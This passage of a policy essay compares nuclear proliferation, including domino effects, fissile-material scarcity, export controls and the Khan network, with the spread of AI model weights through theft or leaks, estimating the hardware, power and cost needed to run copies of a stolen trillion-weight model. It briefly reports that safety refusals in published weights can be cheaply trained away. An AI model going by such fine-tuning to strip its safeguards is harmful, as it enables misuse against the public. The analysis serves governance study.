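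Fuhrmann doubted that 1964 was such a sharp break, citing quotations from 1957 and 1958. Miller grants that officials worried about nuclear dominoes before the Chinese test, and that Fuhrmann is right to question how much the worry grew. Miller could not measure the change directly because Washington has released only some of its old estimates, and those are not a random sample. Instead, he read the main ones and compared them.

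The historian Jayita Sarkar asked whether fear of nuclear dominoes was really separate from fear of Communist ones. Miller had studied officials involved in decisions on both proliferation and Vietnam in 1964 and 1965, and found a moderate association between strong belief in one kind of domino and belief in the other. The officials' fears are therefore weaker evidence of a nuclear domino effect, since some of them apparently expected dominoes to fall in general and were not responding to particular news from Tokyo or Canberra.

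Macdonald's objection is the most serious. Miller relies mainly on American archives, and he tends to judge whether a threat worked by whether the other government complied. But a government can comply for other reasons. It can also believe a threat and continue its nuclear work. She suggests that Taiwan may have done this because it expected the United States to abandon it anyway, or because it hoped to keep the work secret. Miller fully agrees that the book needed more evidence from inside these governments. He says that few of the documents are public and that he could not read all the languages.

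### Counting the links

A simple piece of bookkeeping, which none of these scholars uses, helps to show what they are arguing about:

*new holders caused = candidates × share that start × share that finish*

Suppose eight countries were in a position to react to China's test. Miller counts four that started work on a bomb, or half, and one of those four finished, which gives 8 × ½ × ¼ = 1. With sixteen candidates, the share that started falls to a quarter and the result is still 1. The choice of candidates matters a great deal in a forecast, because a forecaster has to guess the shares in advance, but it doesn't change the count afterwards.

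India's bomb then led to Pakistan's. American estimates of the time treated Pakistan as reacting to India's bomb, though historians usually date Pakistan's decision to 1972, before the Indian test, when it had just lost a war to India and India was close to a bomb. Pakistan's own bomb has led to no others, unless one counts the technology that Khan sold abroad. Since 1964, then, China's bomb has led to one more, India's to one and Pakistan's to none. A cascade grows only if each new nuclear state leads to more than one other on average, and these three did not.

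Miller and the sceptics disagree about the share of states that finish a bomb. By Bleek's count, about one in three states that explored a weapons programme ended up with deliverable weapons. The rate after China's test was similar, at one in four, and the numbers are too small to tell the two rates apart. A sceptic can say that Japan, Taiwan and Australia gave up, as most countries that consider a bomb do. But Bleek's list includes many countries that the United States also pressured, so his rate already includes the effect of American pressure.

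For a leaked AI model, the last share would be close to one, so only the number of candidates and their interest in having the model would limit the total.

### Two readings of the same record

After China's test, four countries started and one finished. At least three stories fit that result:

| Of the four, how many would have finished if left alone | How many of those did outsiders stop | New holders after China's test |
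|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

The top row is roughly Mueller's view. The bottom row is an extreme version of Miller's argument; Miller himself says only that American efforts were important. The outcome is the same in every row, so we can't tell from the absence of a cascade which row is true. We would need to know either how strong the pressure was or how much effect the restraint had, and we observe only their combined result.

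Restraint at step 3 is even harder to see, because a government that gives up before it starts may leave no trace. Fuhrmann compares this with speeding, where testing whether traffic laws work means looking at the drivers who kept to the limit as well as at the tickets. Among countries that did not pursue the bomb, those that never wanted it look the same from outside as those that wanted it and decided against it.

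The best way to test this would be to find cases where the restraint was missing. These are few, but Sarkar lists several in which Washington did not apply its own policy. In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the Carter and Reagan administrations tolerated Pakistan's programme because they needed Pakistan's help. Sarkar offers these as evidence that American policy was less consistent and less effective than Miller claims. But India and Pakistan are also the only two links in the chain where the expected bomb followed. Threatened states finished their bombs when Washington relaxed its pressure, as one would expect if that pressure was strong and mattered.

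Two cases are weak evidence, though. India and Pakistan had each fought a war with the neighbour they feared, so they may have been the most determined of the candidates. Washington may also have eased its pressure because it doubted it could stop them, in which case their determination explains both the bombs and the leniency.

Miller also compares periods. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened sanctions against states that were building a bomb, and it offered Britain and France nuclear help once they had built one. From the 1960s on it put pressure on allies too, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes. No country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several other countries have. In slides for a 2015 talk, Miller made the strong claim that tougher American policy "largely explains" the decline in proliferation.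 The pattern is good evidence that restraint works at steps 3 and 4, and the evidence on sanctions and guarantees shows more about how it works. The pattern is much weaker evidence about step 2, because American pressure would also stop a country that wanted a bomb for reasons unrelated to a neighbour's.

The years around 1970 show the difference. President Nixon took little interest in non-proliferation from 1969 to 1973, and by Miller's count Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976. So many starts in so short a time suggest that restraint had been holding back a lot of demand. But of the four, only Pakistan was clearly responding to a neighbour's nuclear progress. Such hidden demand would count against the view that the bomb has little appeal, but it would not show that one bomb causes another.

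Records from the countries that stopped would help most. If China's bomb was the cause, cabinet papers from Tokyo, Canberra and Taipei should show ministers taking up the idea of a bomb soon after October 1964 and giving China as the reason. If American pressure ended the plans, ministers should have decided to stop after a particular American warning and mentioned it. If the sceptics are right, the plans should have had few backers and been dropped because of cost or indifference before any American objected. Some papers might show a mixture, and the answer may differ among the three capitals.

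East Asia may now be providing a test of its own, if American security guarantees really have weakened. If the guarantees fade and South Korea and Japan still don't build nuclear weapons, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics. A South Korean bomb would be harder to interpret. As Macdonald notes, a weaker American commitment reduces Washington's influence over its allies and also gives them a reason of their own to want nuclear weapons. Seoul might be reacting to North Korea's bomb, to the loss of American protection, or to both.

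## Scarce material and supply controls in the nuclear case

To build a bomb, South Korea would first need highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and its power stations provide neither in usable form. A typical power reactor runs on uranium with 3.5 to 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, while weapons-grade uranium usually has 90 per cent or more. Any plutonium the reactor produces is still mixed into the spent fuel. Every country that has wanted a bomb because a neighbour had one has faced this problem, so scarce material is the simplest explanation for why so few of them built one. Other governments could also restrict the supply, because an exporter can refuse to sell a plant that makes the material.

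### How much material a bomb needs

The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". It defines one as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*).

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | enough to contain 25 kg of uranium-235 |
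| Low-enriched uranium | enough to contain 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

The amounts in the last two rows are larger because a state could not use that material directly. It would have to enrich the uranium further, or turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor.

The IAEA uses its significant quantities to decide how often to inspect, so that a state cannot remove one significant quantity between visits. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, and Moore says people often mistake them for the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Moore thinks there is arguably a gap in the system, since a state might divert enough for a weapon without taking a full significant quantity.

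Uranium itself is not scarce, and the IAEA's safeguards do not apply to mining and ore processing. Enriching it is difficult because uranium-235 and the far more common uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ in weight by only about one per cent, so a plant has to repeat a very slight separation many times. For decades after 1945, the main method was gaseous diffusion, which required enormous plants and huge amounts of electricity. Only wealthy, technologically advanced countries could enrich uranium in those years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*.

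On the plutonium route, spent fuel is treated in a reprocessing plant, which has to handle intensely radioactive material. American scientists developed reprocessing for the wartime bomb. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they later found a civilian use for it because they wrongly expected the world to run short of cheap uranium. A government that wanted a reprocessing plant could therefore say it was for electricity.

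### What the exporters agreed to control

The United States was trying to keep enrichment technology scarce long before the NPT. The National Security Archive's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* describes US opposition to Brazil's attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany in 1954. In February 1960 an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission sent the State Department a report, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, which found that centrifuges could put uranium-235 within reach of 20 to 30 foreign countries. Union Carbide, a company working for the commission, thought that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. Its study is in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The United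 States and its allies agreed in 1960 to keep centrifuge work secret. The agreement has lasted, but it did not stop Khan from copying the Dutch designs.

India's test in 1974 led exporters to go further. That year they drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, first known as the London Club, set voluntary guidelines for other sensitive exports, and its members wrote the guidelines into their own laws. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group extended the guidelines to ordinary industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. Robichaud, in Asterisk, credits the controls as a whole with raising the expense, time and risk of building a bomb.

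Supply controls had their clearest effect on sales of complete plants. In 1975 and 1976 South Korea and Pakistan both tried to buy large reprocessing plants from France, and neither sale went through. This helped to end South Korea's weapons programme, but Pakistan continued its own by relying on Khan's enrichment plants instead.

The effect on speed is harder to measure, but Iran's case gives some idea of it. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, report that Iran got its first centrifuge blueprints and components from abroad in 1987. It did not begin testing its first complete group of linked centrifuges until April 2006, nineteen years later. Export controls can account for only part of that delay, because Iran also suspended enrichment for more than two years while it negotiated.

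Wood and colleagues also explain why exporters cannot simply ban the technology. Centrifuges are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. Even if a country's own plant enriches uranium at triple the market price, it adds less than 10 per cent to the cost of the country's nuclear electricity, and the government can defend that extra cost as insurance against losing its fuel supply. Yet a plant big enough to supply one commercial reactor could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Wood and colleagues add that denial can backfire. Efforts to keep centrifuges from some states have helped make the machines a symbol of power, which the governments of Iran and Pakistan have used to win support at home.

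### Kemp's challenge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the State Department, thinks the barrier these controls depend on has largely gone. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that exporters could control. The weapon's technology has not advanced since then, while the skills and machine tools of ordinary countries have improved.

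The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of wartime and later uranium enrichment. The wartime enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, and Kemp thought it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Beyond the plant, a weapons programme also has to pay for trained people, failed attempts, the weapon itself and a way to deliver it.

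Kemp's main evidence is the history of about twenty centrifuge programmes. He also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Describing his results, Jenkins says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help, and that several others could have. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Either count is about two-thirds of the total. Some of the teams were tiny. Australia's began in the 1960s with two engineers and had no more than six researchers during its first three years.

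In an interview about the article for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Existing controls would not have stopped the programmes he studied. Yet most of the countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. If they had the means, something other than scarcity held them back, and Kemp concludes that policy should concentrate on why states want the bomb.

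This is an argument by elimination. Kemp's research shows what countries were able to do, and in the article he leaves it to others to study why they abstained. In the interview he suggests some reasons, mainly the value of good relations with the United States and a widespread belief that responsible countries do without nuclear weapons, but neither follows from the centrifuge histories.

### Replies to Kemp

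Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, accepts most of this. He stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. Jenkins argues that they still force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time finding out why its machines fail, and that they make advanced centrifuges harder to get. Kemp agrees on both points and adds that controls help block routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges. That is a large concession, because several states, including India and North Korea, used plutonium for their first explosions.

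The countries Kemp cites as having developed the technology without help and stopped short of a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden, are rich, with strong industries and good relations with Washington. The governments that most wanted a weapon relied on foreign help. Pakistan started from Dutch blueprints, and Iran and Libya bought from Khan. Iraq's programme began in 1987 but made little progress until several disaffected German engineers joined it, and when war came in January 1991 Iraq was still only testing a modified copy of an old European machine. If the technology were as accessible as Kemp thinks, at least some of these governments would probably have managed without foreign help.

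Kemp can reply that these states took help because it was available, which does not show that they needed it. His best evidence is North Korea. MIT News reported that he searched public sources and found signs that the country may have got round import restrictions and learned to make centrifuge equipment itself. He explains Iraq and Libya by arguing that the hard part is now running a research and development programme, and that their political and bureaucratic institutions were bad at it. He accepts that technology controls made those weaknesses worse.

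I think that is the right way to read the two cases, but it leaves more room for scarcity than his title suggests. A badly run state that is also short of parts may fail where it would have succeeded with either better management or enough parts. Scarcity has mattered most for a few governments that were eager for a bomb and poor at engineering, and these were also among the ones that worried others most.

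### Know-how that documents do not carry

Like equipment and material, the tacit knowledge that weapons designers depend on is hard to pass on. It is skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes the best-known case for its importance, based partly on interviews with designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers described judgement that came from years of working beside experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results.

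MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that even countries with excellent information about the bomb did not build one quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it, but they still had to repeat many of the experiments and calculations, and they did not test a bomb until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. The Americans had tested one a little over two years after opening the laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die out with the people who had it, and the world could in a sense uninvent the bomb.

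The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because a slow programme may have been waiting for material while its designers were still learning. Wellerstein's account attributes the pace of the Soviet programme mainly to raw materials, and Britain had to build reactors and a separation plant before it had any plutonium of its own. The repeated experiments are better evidence because they show that scientists who already had the answers could not safely rely on them.

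The need for tacit knowledge slows newcomers down but does not keep them out. South Africa built its arsenal with no nuclear test on record. In an exchange of letters in *Physics Today*, Carrigan (2008) thought it unlikely that governments could completely stop the spread of weapons knowledge. Kemp's histories suggest much the same about centrifuges, since most of the teams he studied worked out the missing skills themselves. Hiring people who already have the skills is faster, as Iraq found with its German engineers.

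### Help from other states, and from Khan

States that could not make the material, or did not want to wait, looked for a supplier. In his 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied which governments gave "sensitive nuclear assistance", meaning weapons-grade material, a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, or help with designing a weapon. He found that strategic motives explained this assistance much better than financial ones. A government was more likely to help if it had no military power over the recipient that the help could weaken, if the two shared an enemy, and if it did not depend on a superpower that could punish it.

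The reasoning is that a new bomb most harms countries that could otherwise threaten or invade the new nuclear state. The United States could send forces almost anywhere, so it had something to lose from nearly every new arsenal. When France helped Israel with a reactor and a reprocessing plant in the late 1950s, it had little power over Israel to lose, and both countries were hostile to Nasser's Egypt. China later helped Pakistan, which shared its rivalry with India. The same reasoning also explains why the Nuclear Suppliers Group could work at all, since most of the main exporters were either powerful themselves or allied to a superpower that objected to proliferation.

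Khan's network fits this account less well. He and his associates made money from it, and historians still disagree about how much the Pakistani government knew. It was also much harder for exporters to police, because it ran through private middlemen and sold used parts along with the drawings.

| State | Its dealings with Khan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | bought blueprints and parts, the first in 1987 | large enrichment plants, no weapon |
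| Iraq | turned down his offer, fearing a trap | no weapon |
| Libya | bought centrifuge equipment | gave up in 2003, and most of the equipment went to the United States |
| North Korea | in contact with him, according to reports in 2002 | first test in 2006, mainly using plutonium |

The date for Iran comes from Iran's statements to the IAEA and puts the start of Khan's foreign sales a few years before the early 1990s. On the public evidence, none of the four built its first bomb with Khan's machines. His sales may still have mattered later. Wood and colleagues knew of no North Korean enrichment plant in 2008, but in 2010 North Korea showed one to a visiting American scientist. Iran's plants grew out of equipment Khan sold. By 2014 Iran was negotiating over them with six other governments, and Jenkins put the number of centrifuges at 19,000.

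One determined seller evaded the controls for more than a decade, yet few new nuclear states resulted. This supports the view that building a bomb takes more than designs and parts. But it is a poor guide to how safe the next leak would be, because three of the four governments also came under heavy foreign pressure or attack before they could finish.

### How much scarcity explains

McKinney's 31 latent states give a rough test. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so about two-thirds of the 31 had some ability to make the scarce material but did not build a bomb. Some had only small facilities, and a laboratory that can separate a few grams of plutonium is far from producing one significant quantity. But the group also includes Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and a shortage of engineers does not explain why those countries have no bomb.

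The record of civilian nuclear power also suggests that technical ability is not the main restraint on proliferation. If it were, countries with reactors would have built bombs much more often than they did. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that an energy programme makes a state more able to build a weapon, but finds that political effects largely cancel this out, because the programme attracts outside attention and gives the government more to lose from sanctions.

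Scarcity of fissile material explains more about why countries did not get the bomb in the early decades than it does later. When enrichment meant gaseous diffusion, scarcity put the bomb out of reach of most poor countries, whether or not they wanted it. It explains much less about the countries that worried forecasters then. Sweden, Canada and West Germany were on forecasters' lists because they had the industry to build a bomb. After the 1970s, scarcity is a good part of the reason Libya and Iraq did not get the bomb, and a small part of the reason almost every other country did not.

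The scarcity of fissile material slowed nearly every state that sought a bomb, including those that succeeded, often for so long that the ambition had to survive a change of leader. If anything is to delay the spread of AI models in a similar way, it would have to be computing hardware.

Delaying a weapons programme helps only if someone uses the time to stop it. When France's sale of a plant to South Korea fell through, Washington was pressing Seoul hard, and the programme ended. Pakistan also lost its French plant and needed several more years to make enough enriched uranium for a weapon, but by then Washington was tolerating its programme.

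## Copying a model: what becomes free and what stays scarce

Pakistan still had years of work to do after it got Khan's blueprints, but someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only computers to run it. The number of computers would depend on the model and what the thief wanted to do with it, which limits how far a hardware shortage could slow the spread of AI.

### A model of a trillion weights

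Published models are the easiest to measure, because anyone can look up their size and many people have already tried to run them. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral (2026) gives the total as 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active at a time. The model consists largely of specialised sub-networks called experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each step uses four of the 128 experts, along with one that is always on. This reduces calculation but not memory, because the next step may use any of the experts and the computer has to keep them all loaded.

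In the main published version each weight takes up one byte, so the file is about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Suppose someone who has the file wants to move it between two machines they already control, over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second. That takes 14 minutes:

*1.05 trillion bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 840 seconds*

A household downloading at 100 megabits per second would need about a day to copy a one-terabyte model. Each further copy costs as little as the first, whereas a state that has enriched enough uranium for one bomb has to run its plant again to enrich enough for the next.

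Running the model takes more equipment. AI servers usually contain eight accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the model's 1,060-gigabyte file. But a server also needs memory for every task in progress, so Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) advises using two such servers, or one with eight of the newer B300 chips, which together have 2,100 gigabytes. Mistral also published a compressed version of about 610 gigabytes, which needs only four B200 or B300 chips, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*.

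Digital Matters, a trade blog, estimates that renting the hardware costs tens of thousands of dollars a month. It calculates that renting would be cheaper than paying Mistral $2.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of the model's output only if the server produced at least about 17,000 tokens a second, day and night. This implies a rent of about $130 an hour, or roughly $94,000 a month. The figure is rough, but a medium-sized company or any government could afford one server at that price.

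Even a desktop computer can run the model, though slowly. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, says that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts the download, got it running at about 15 tokens a second on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. The file has to be heavily compressed to fit, and Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much this reduces the model's ability.

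The developer also loses control over how people use the model. A company that sells access can watch for abuse and close accounts. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who in 2023 used one graphics chip and $200 to train the refusals out of a model whose weights Meta had published.

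### From one copy to ten thousand

One server might be enough for a small research team. A government that wanted the model for cyberattacks, intelligence analysis or its own AI research would want thousands of copies, meaning separate streams of work, running at once. A server with the weights in memory can run many copies in parallel, so the government would not need thousands of servers. Suppose each copy produces 40 tokens a second, or about 30 words.

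The number of servers then depends on how fast each one is, which varies a great deal with the kind of task. The table estimates what 10,000 copies would need at two assumed speeds. The higher speed is the break-even rate from Digital Matters, at which a company selling output at Mistral's price would just cover that rent. The lower speed is a cautious guess for long tasks, in which each copy has to keep a lot of text in memory.

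| Assumed speed of one server | Copies per server | Servers for 10,000 copies | Accelerators | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens a second | 50 | 200 | 1,600 | $19 million |
| 17,000 tokens a second | 425 | 24 | 192 | $2.3 million |

Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips, according to Lautier, so even the slow case takes fewer than half as many. NVIDIA claims far better results for Mistral Large 3, an earlier model about two-thirds the size, with more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt at 40 tokens a second for each user. That is 125,000 copies per megawatt, so 10,000 copies would need only 80 kilowatts. This is the manufacturer's best case, and copies doing long and complicated work would run more slowly.

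Developers rarely say how big the leading closed models are, so those models may be larger than Large 4. A model five times the size would need roughly five times the memory to run. That would be too much for a desktop computer, but a government could easily provide it.

On the same assumptions, running a million copies would take between 19,000 and 160,000 accelerators, which only a large company or a determined government could assemble. So the shortage of hardware mostly limits how many copies the new holder can run. If the original developer has a hundred times as many chips as the thief, it can run a hundred times as many copies.

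A state with only a small fraction of a significant quantity of fissile material has no bomb, and controls that deny a nuclear programme half its material might stop it altogether. Halving the chips available to run a stolen model only cuts the number of running copies by about half, as long as the model still fits in the remaining chips' memory.

### Chips, power and people

The new holder of a copied model may already have the chips to run it. A country without an enrichment plant cannot get bomb material from ordinary businesses, but almost every country has data centres, and a chip bought to run a bank's chatbot can run a stolen model instead. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. These controls began well after large numbers of capable chips had been sold around the world, and they do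 not affect a buyer who needs only a few dozen servers and can rent them.

In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that buyers were getting round the chip controls by smuggling chips, using types that the controls did not cover, or renting computing power from cloud companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cited reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. It also argued that firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would not dominate chip production for ever, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Sastry and colleagues had also argued that cutting a country off encourages it to build its own supply chain, over which the exporters would have no influence.

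Rented computing can be traced, because the cloud company knows who its customer is or could be made to find out. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, directed officials to write rules for checking foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Sastry and colleagues estimated that this much computation would cost at least $100 million. On the figures above, running ten thousand copies of Large 4 would cost $2.3 million to $19 million a month, so a thief could run them for months before spending that much. A rule to catch people running stolen models would need a much lower threshold, which would also cover many ordinary businesses.

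Electricity becomes a serious obstacle as the number of copies grows. If we also assume that each server draws 20 kilowatts, including cooling, 10,000 copies need between half a megawatt and 4 megawatts, about as much as a factory. A million copies need between 50 and 400 megawatts, and the upper figure is a good part of a power station's output. The buildings and transformers can take years to put in place and are hard to hide.

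Skilled engineers are scarcer than the software they use. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a public guide to running that model with a free program, gives settings for a server with eight H200s. The need for tacit knowledge slowed bomb designers, but such knowledge matters much less when the instructions are online and a mistake wastes only an afternoon. A stolen closed model would come without a public guide and might be designed for the developer's own software or chips, so its new holder would have more to work out. Sastry and colleagues think that "a moderate amount of machine learning expertise" is enough to make use of published weights. That seems right for running a single copy of the biggest models, but keeping a few hundred servers busy and reliable takes a team of specialists.

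### A stolen model ages

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, kept training the model, and released the weights on 29 October. Between the two versions, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28 to 41 per cent, although Mistral measured the preview's score itself. Anyone who had copied the weights on 6 October would have been 13 points behind the released version.

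A warhead does not go out of date the way a model does. It needs maintenance, but a bomb built to a 1960s design can still destroy a city, and other governments will treat its owner accordingly. AI Frontiers calls the value of nuclear weapons binary, since even the oldest and crudest weapon makes a huge difference to a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how good the model is. On this view, a stolen model is more like a stolen fighter aircraft, which is worth most while the other side has nothing better.

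The comparison works for competition between states but is less reassuring about misuse, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen can still do so after a better model appears. The danger then depends on whether newer models help the defenders. In computer security they may, since a better model can help find and fix a program's weaknesses before someone with the older model exploits them. In biology the defenders may have no such advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, draw this distinction and advise governments to respond early to abilities that favour the attacker.

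The thief can also slow the stolen model's ageing by training it further. That takes chips and skilled people, but far fewer of both than starting from nothing. The model can help by writing code and running experiments, whereas a stolen warhead does not help build the next one. The thief does not get the training data, unpublished methods or staff that the developer uses to produce its next model. A thief with few chips and no research team would therefore fall behind quickly, while a rival laboratory with plenty of both might use the stolen weights to catch up.

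### How far chips resemble uranium

Sastry and colleagues develop their comparison of training with uranium enrichment in an appendix. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor. Governments track uranium through records, serial numbers, export controls and inspections. Sastry and colleagues suggest governments could track advanced chips in similar ways.

In one respect, chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each type of industrial good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. By one estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were data-centre AI chips, so a government could monitor them without monitoring the chips in every phone and car. But chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material.

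The paper points out that the comparison is inexact. In training, data is the material and chips are the machines that process it, so a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

This version of the analogy suits stolen weights better, and it helps the case for controlling chips. A state that has acquired highly enriched uranium no longer needs centrifuges to build a bomb, so controlling centrifuges gives no influence over it. But whoever acquires a model needs chips for as long as they want to use it, so a government that controls chips keeps some influence even after the weights are stolen. How much influence depends on how many chips they need, and running a model takes far fewer than training one.

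The paper concedes a serious limit to the nuclear comparison, that there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". It cites Kemp's work on centrifuges as evidence that information about a bomb is often not enough to produce one. Published weights, by contrast, let someone skip the training computation that chip controls are meant to police. The paper concludes that developers need strong security and that governments should make rules before dangerous weights become widely available. AI Frontiers goes further, arguing that AI has no real counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, so an export cartel of the nuclear kind would have no comparable material to restrict.

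That goes too far for training, where advanced chips are still hard to replace. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are generally sceptical of the nuclear comparison, but they accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs and that governments could use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models. They think that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading. The nuclear case suggests that controls on chips could delay a country that wants to train its own model, as controls on enrichment technology delayed Iran and Libya, but would do little to delay one that already has the weights.

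### Falling costs

Even the delay in training gets shorter every year. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a simple model. A developer's money buys a certain number of calculations, depending on how good and how cheap chips are. Those calculations produce a certain level of performance, depending on how efficient the training methods are. If *i* is the money invested and *p* is the performance, then

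*p = f(h(i))*

where *h* turns money into calculations and *f* turns calculations into performance. Both improve with time. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, which the authors call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

They report that the number of calculations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. Better methods also halved the computation needed for a standard image recognition test every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these improvements would halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every six and a half months. Prices from the same period fell at roughly that rate. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. OpenAI's language model GPT-3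 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

If the same trend holds, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $8 million in two years and a little over $2 million in three. It is uncertain whether the trend applies to the largest models, since those rates come mostly from image recognition and much smaller systems. Nuclear costs also fell as centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, but that took decades, and building a bomb still required a dedicated plant.

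The same improvements help the leading developers, who can build a better model with the same money and usually spend more each year. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest investors to discover dangerous abilities first and smaller ones to reach them later. The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because improving the model further doesn't help.

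Stealing a model mainly saves time, because the thief gets today what a poorer developer could build for itself in a few years. Sastry and colleagues draw the same conclusion about controls on computing power. They think these controls may determine when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, without stopping its spread. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before a capability spreads to prepare.

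### One leak is enough

Each new country in a nuclear proliferation cascade has to decide to build a bomb and then finish building it, whereas an AI model spreads if any one of its holders shares it, publishes it or loses control of it.

Suppose that five organisations hold models of about the same ability, and that each has a 5 per cent chance per year of letting its weights out. Both numbers are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real chance. If *p* is the yearly chance for each holder, *n* the number of holders and *t* the number of years, then

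*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)*

For five holders over three years this is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54 per cent. Over four months it is 8 per cent.

| Holders, each with a 5 per cent yearly chance (assumed) | Four months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 8% | 23% | 54% |
| 10 | 16% | 40% | 79% |

Which column applies depends on the lead, meaning the time before outsiders could train or download an equally good model without a leak. After that, a leak gives no one a new ability. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download. If the lead is four months, the five holders will probably prevent a leak until it ends, but the ability then spreads anyway. If it is three years, preventing a leak would delay the spread much longer, but the holders will probably fail. On these assumptions,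 leaks would shorten a three-year lead to about 25 months on average, and a four-month lead by only a few days.

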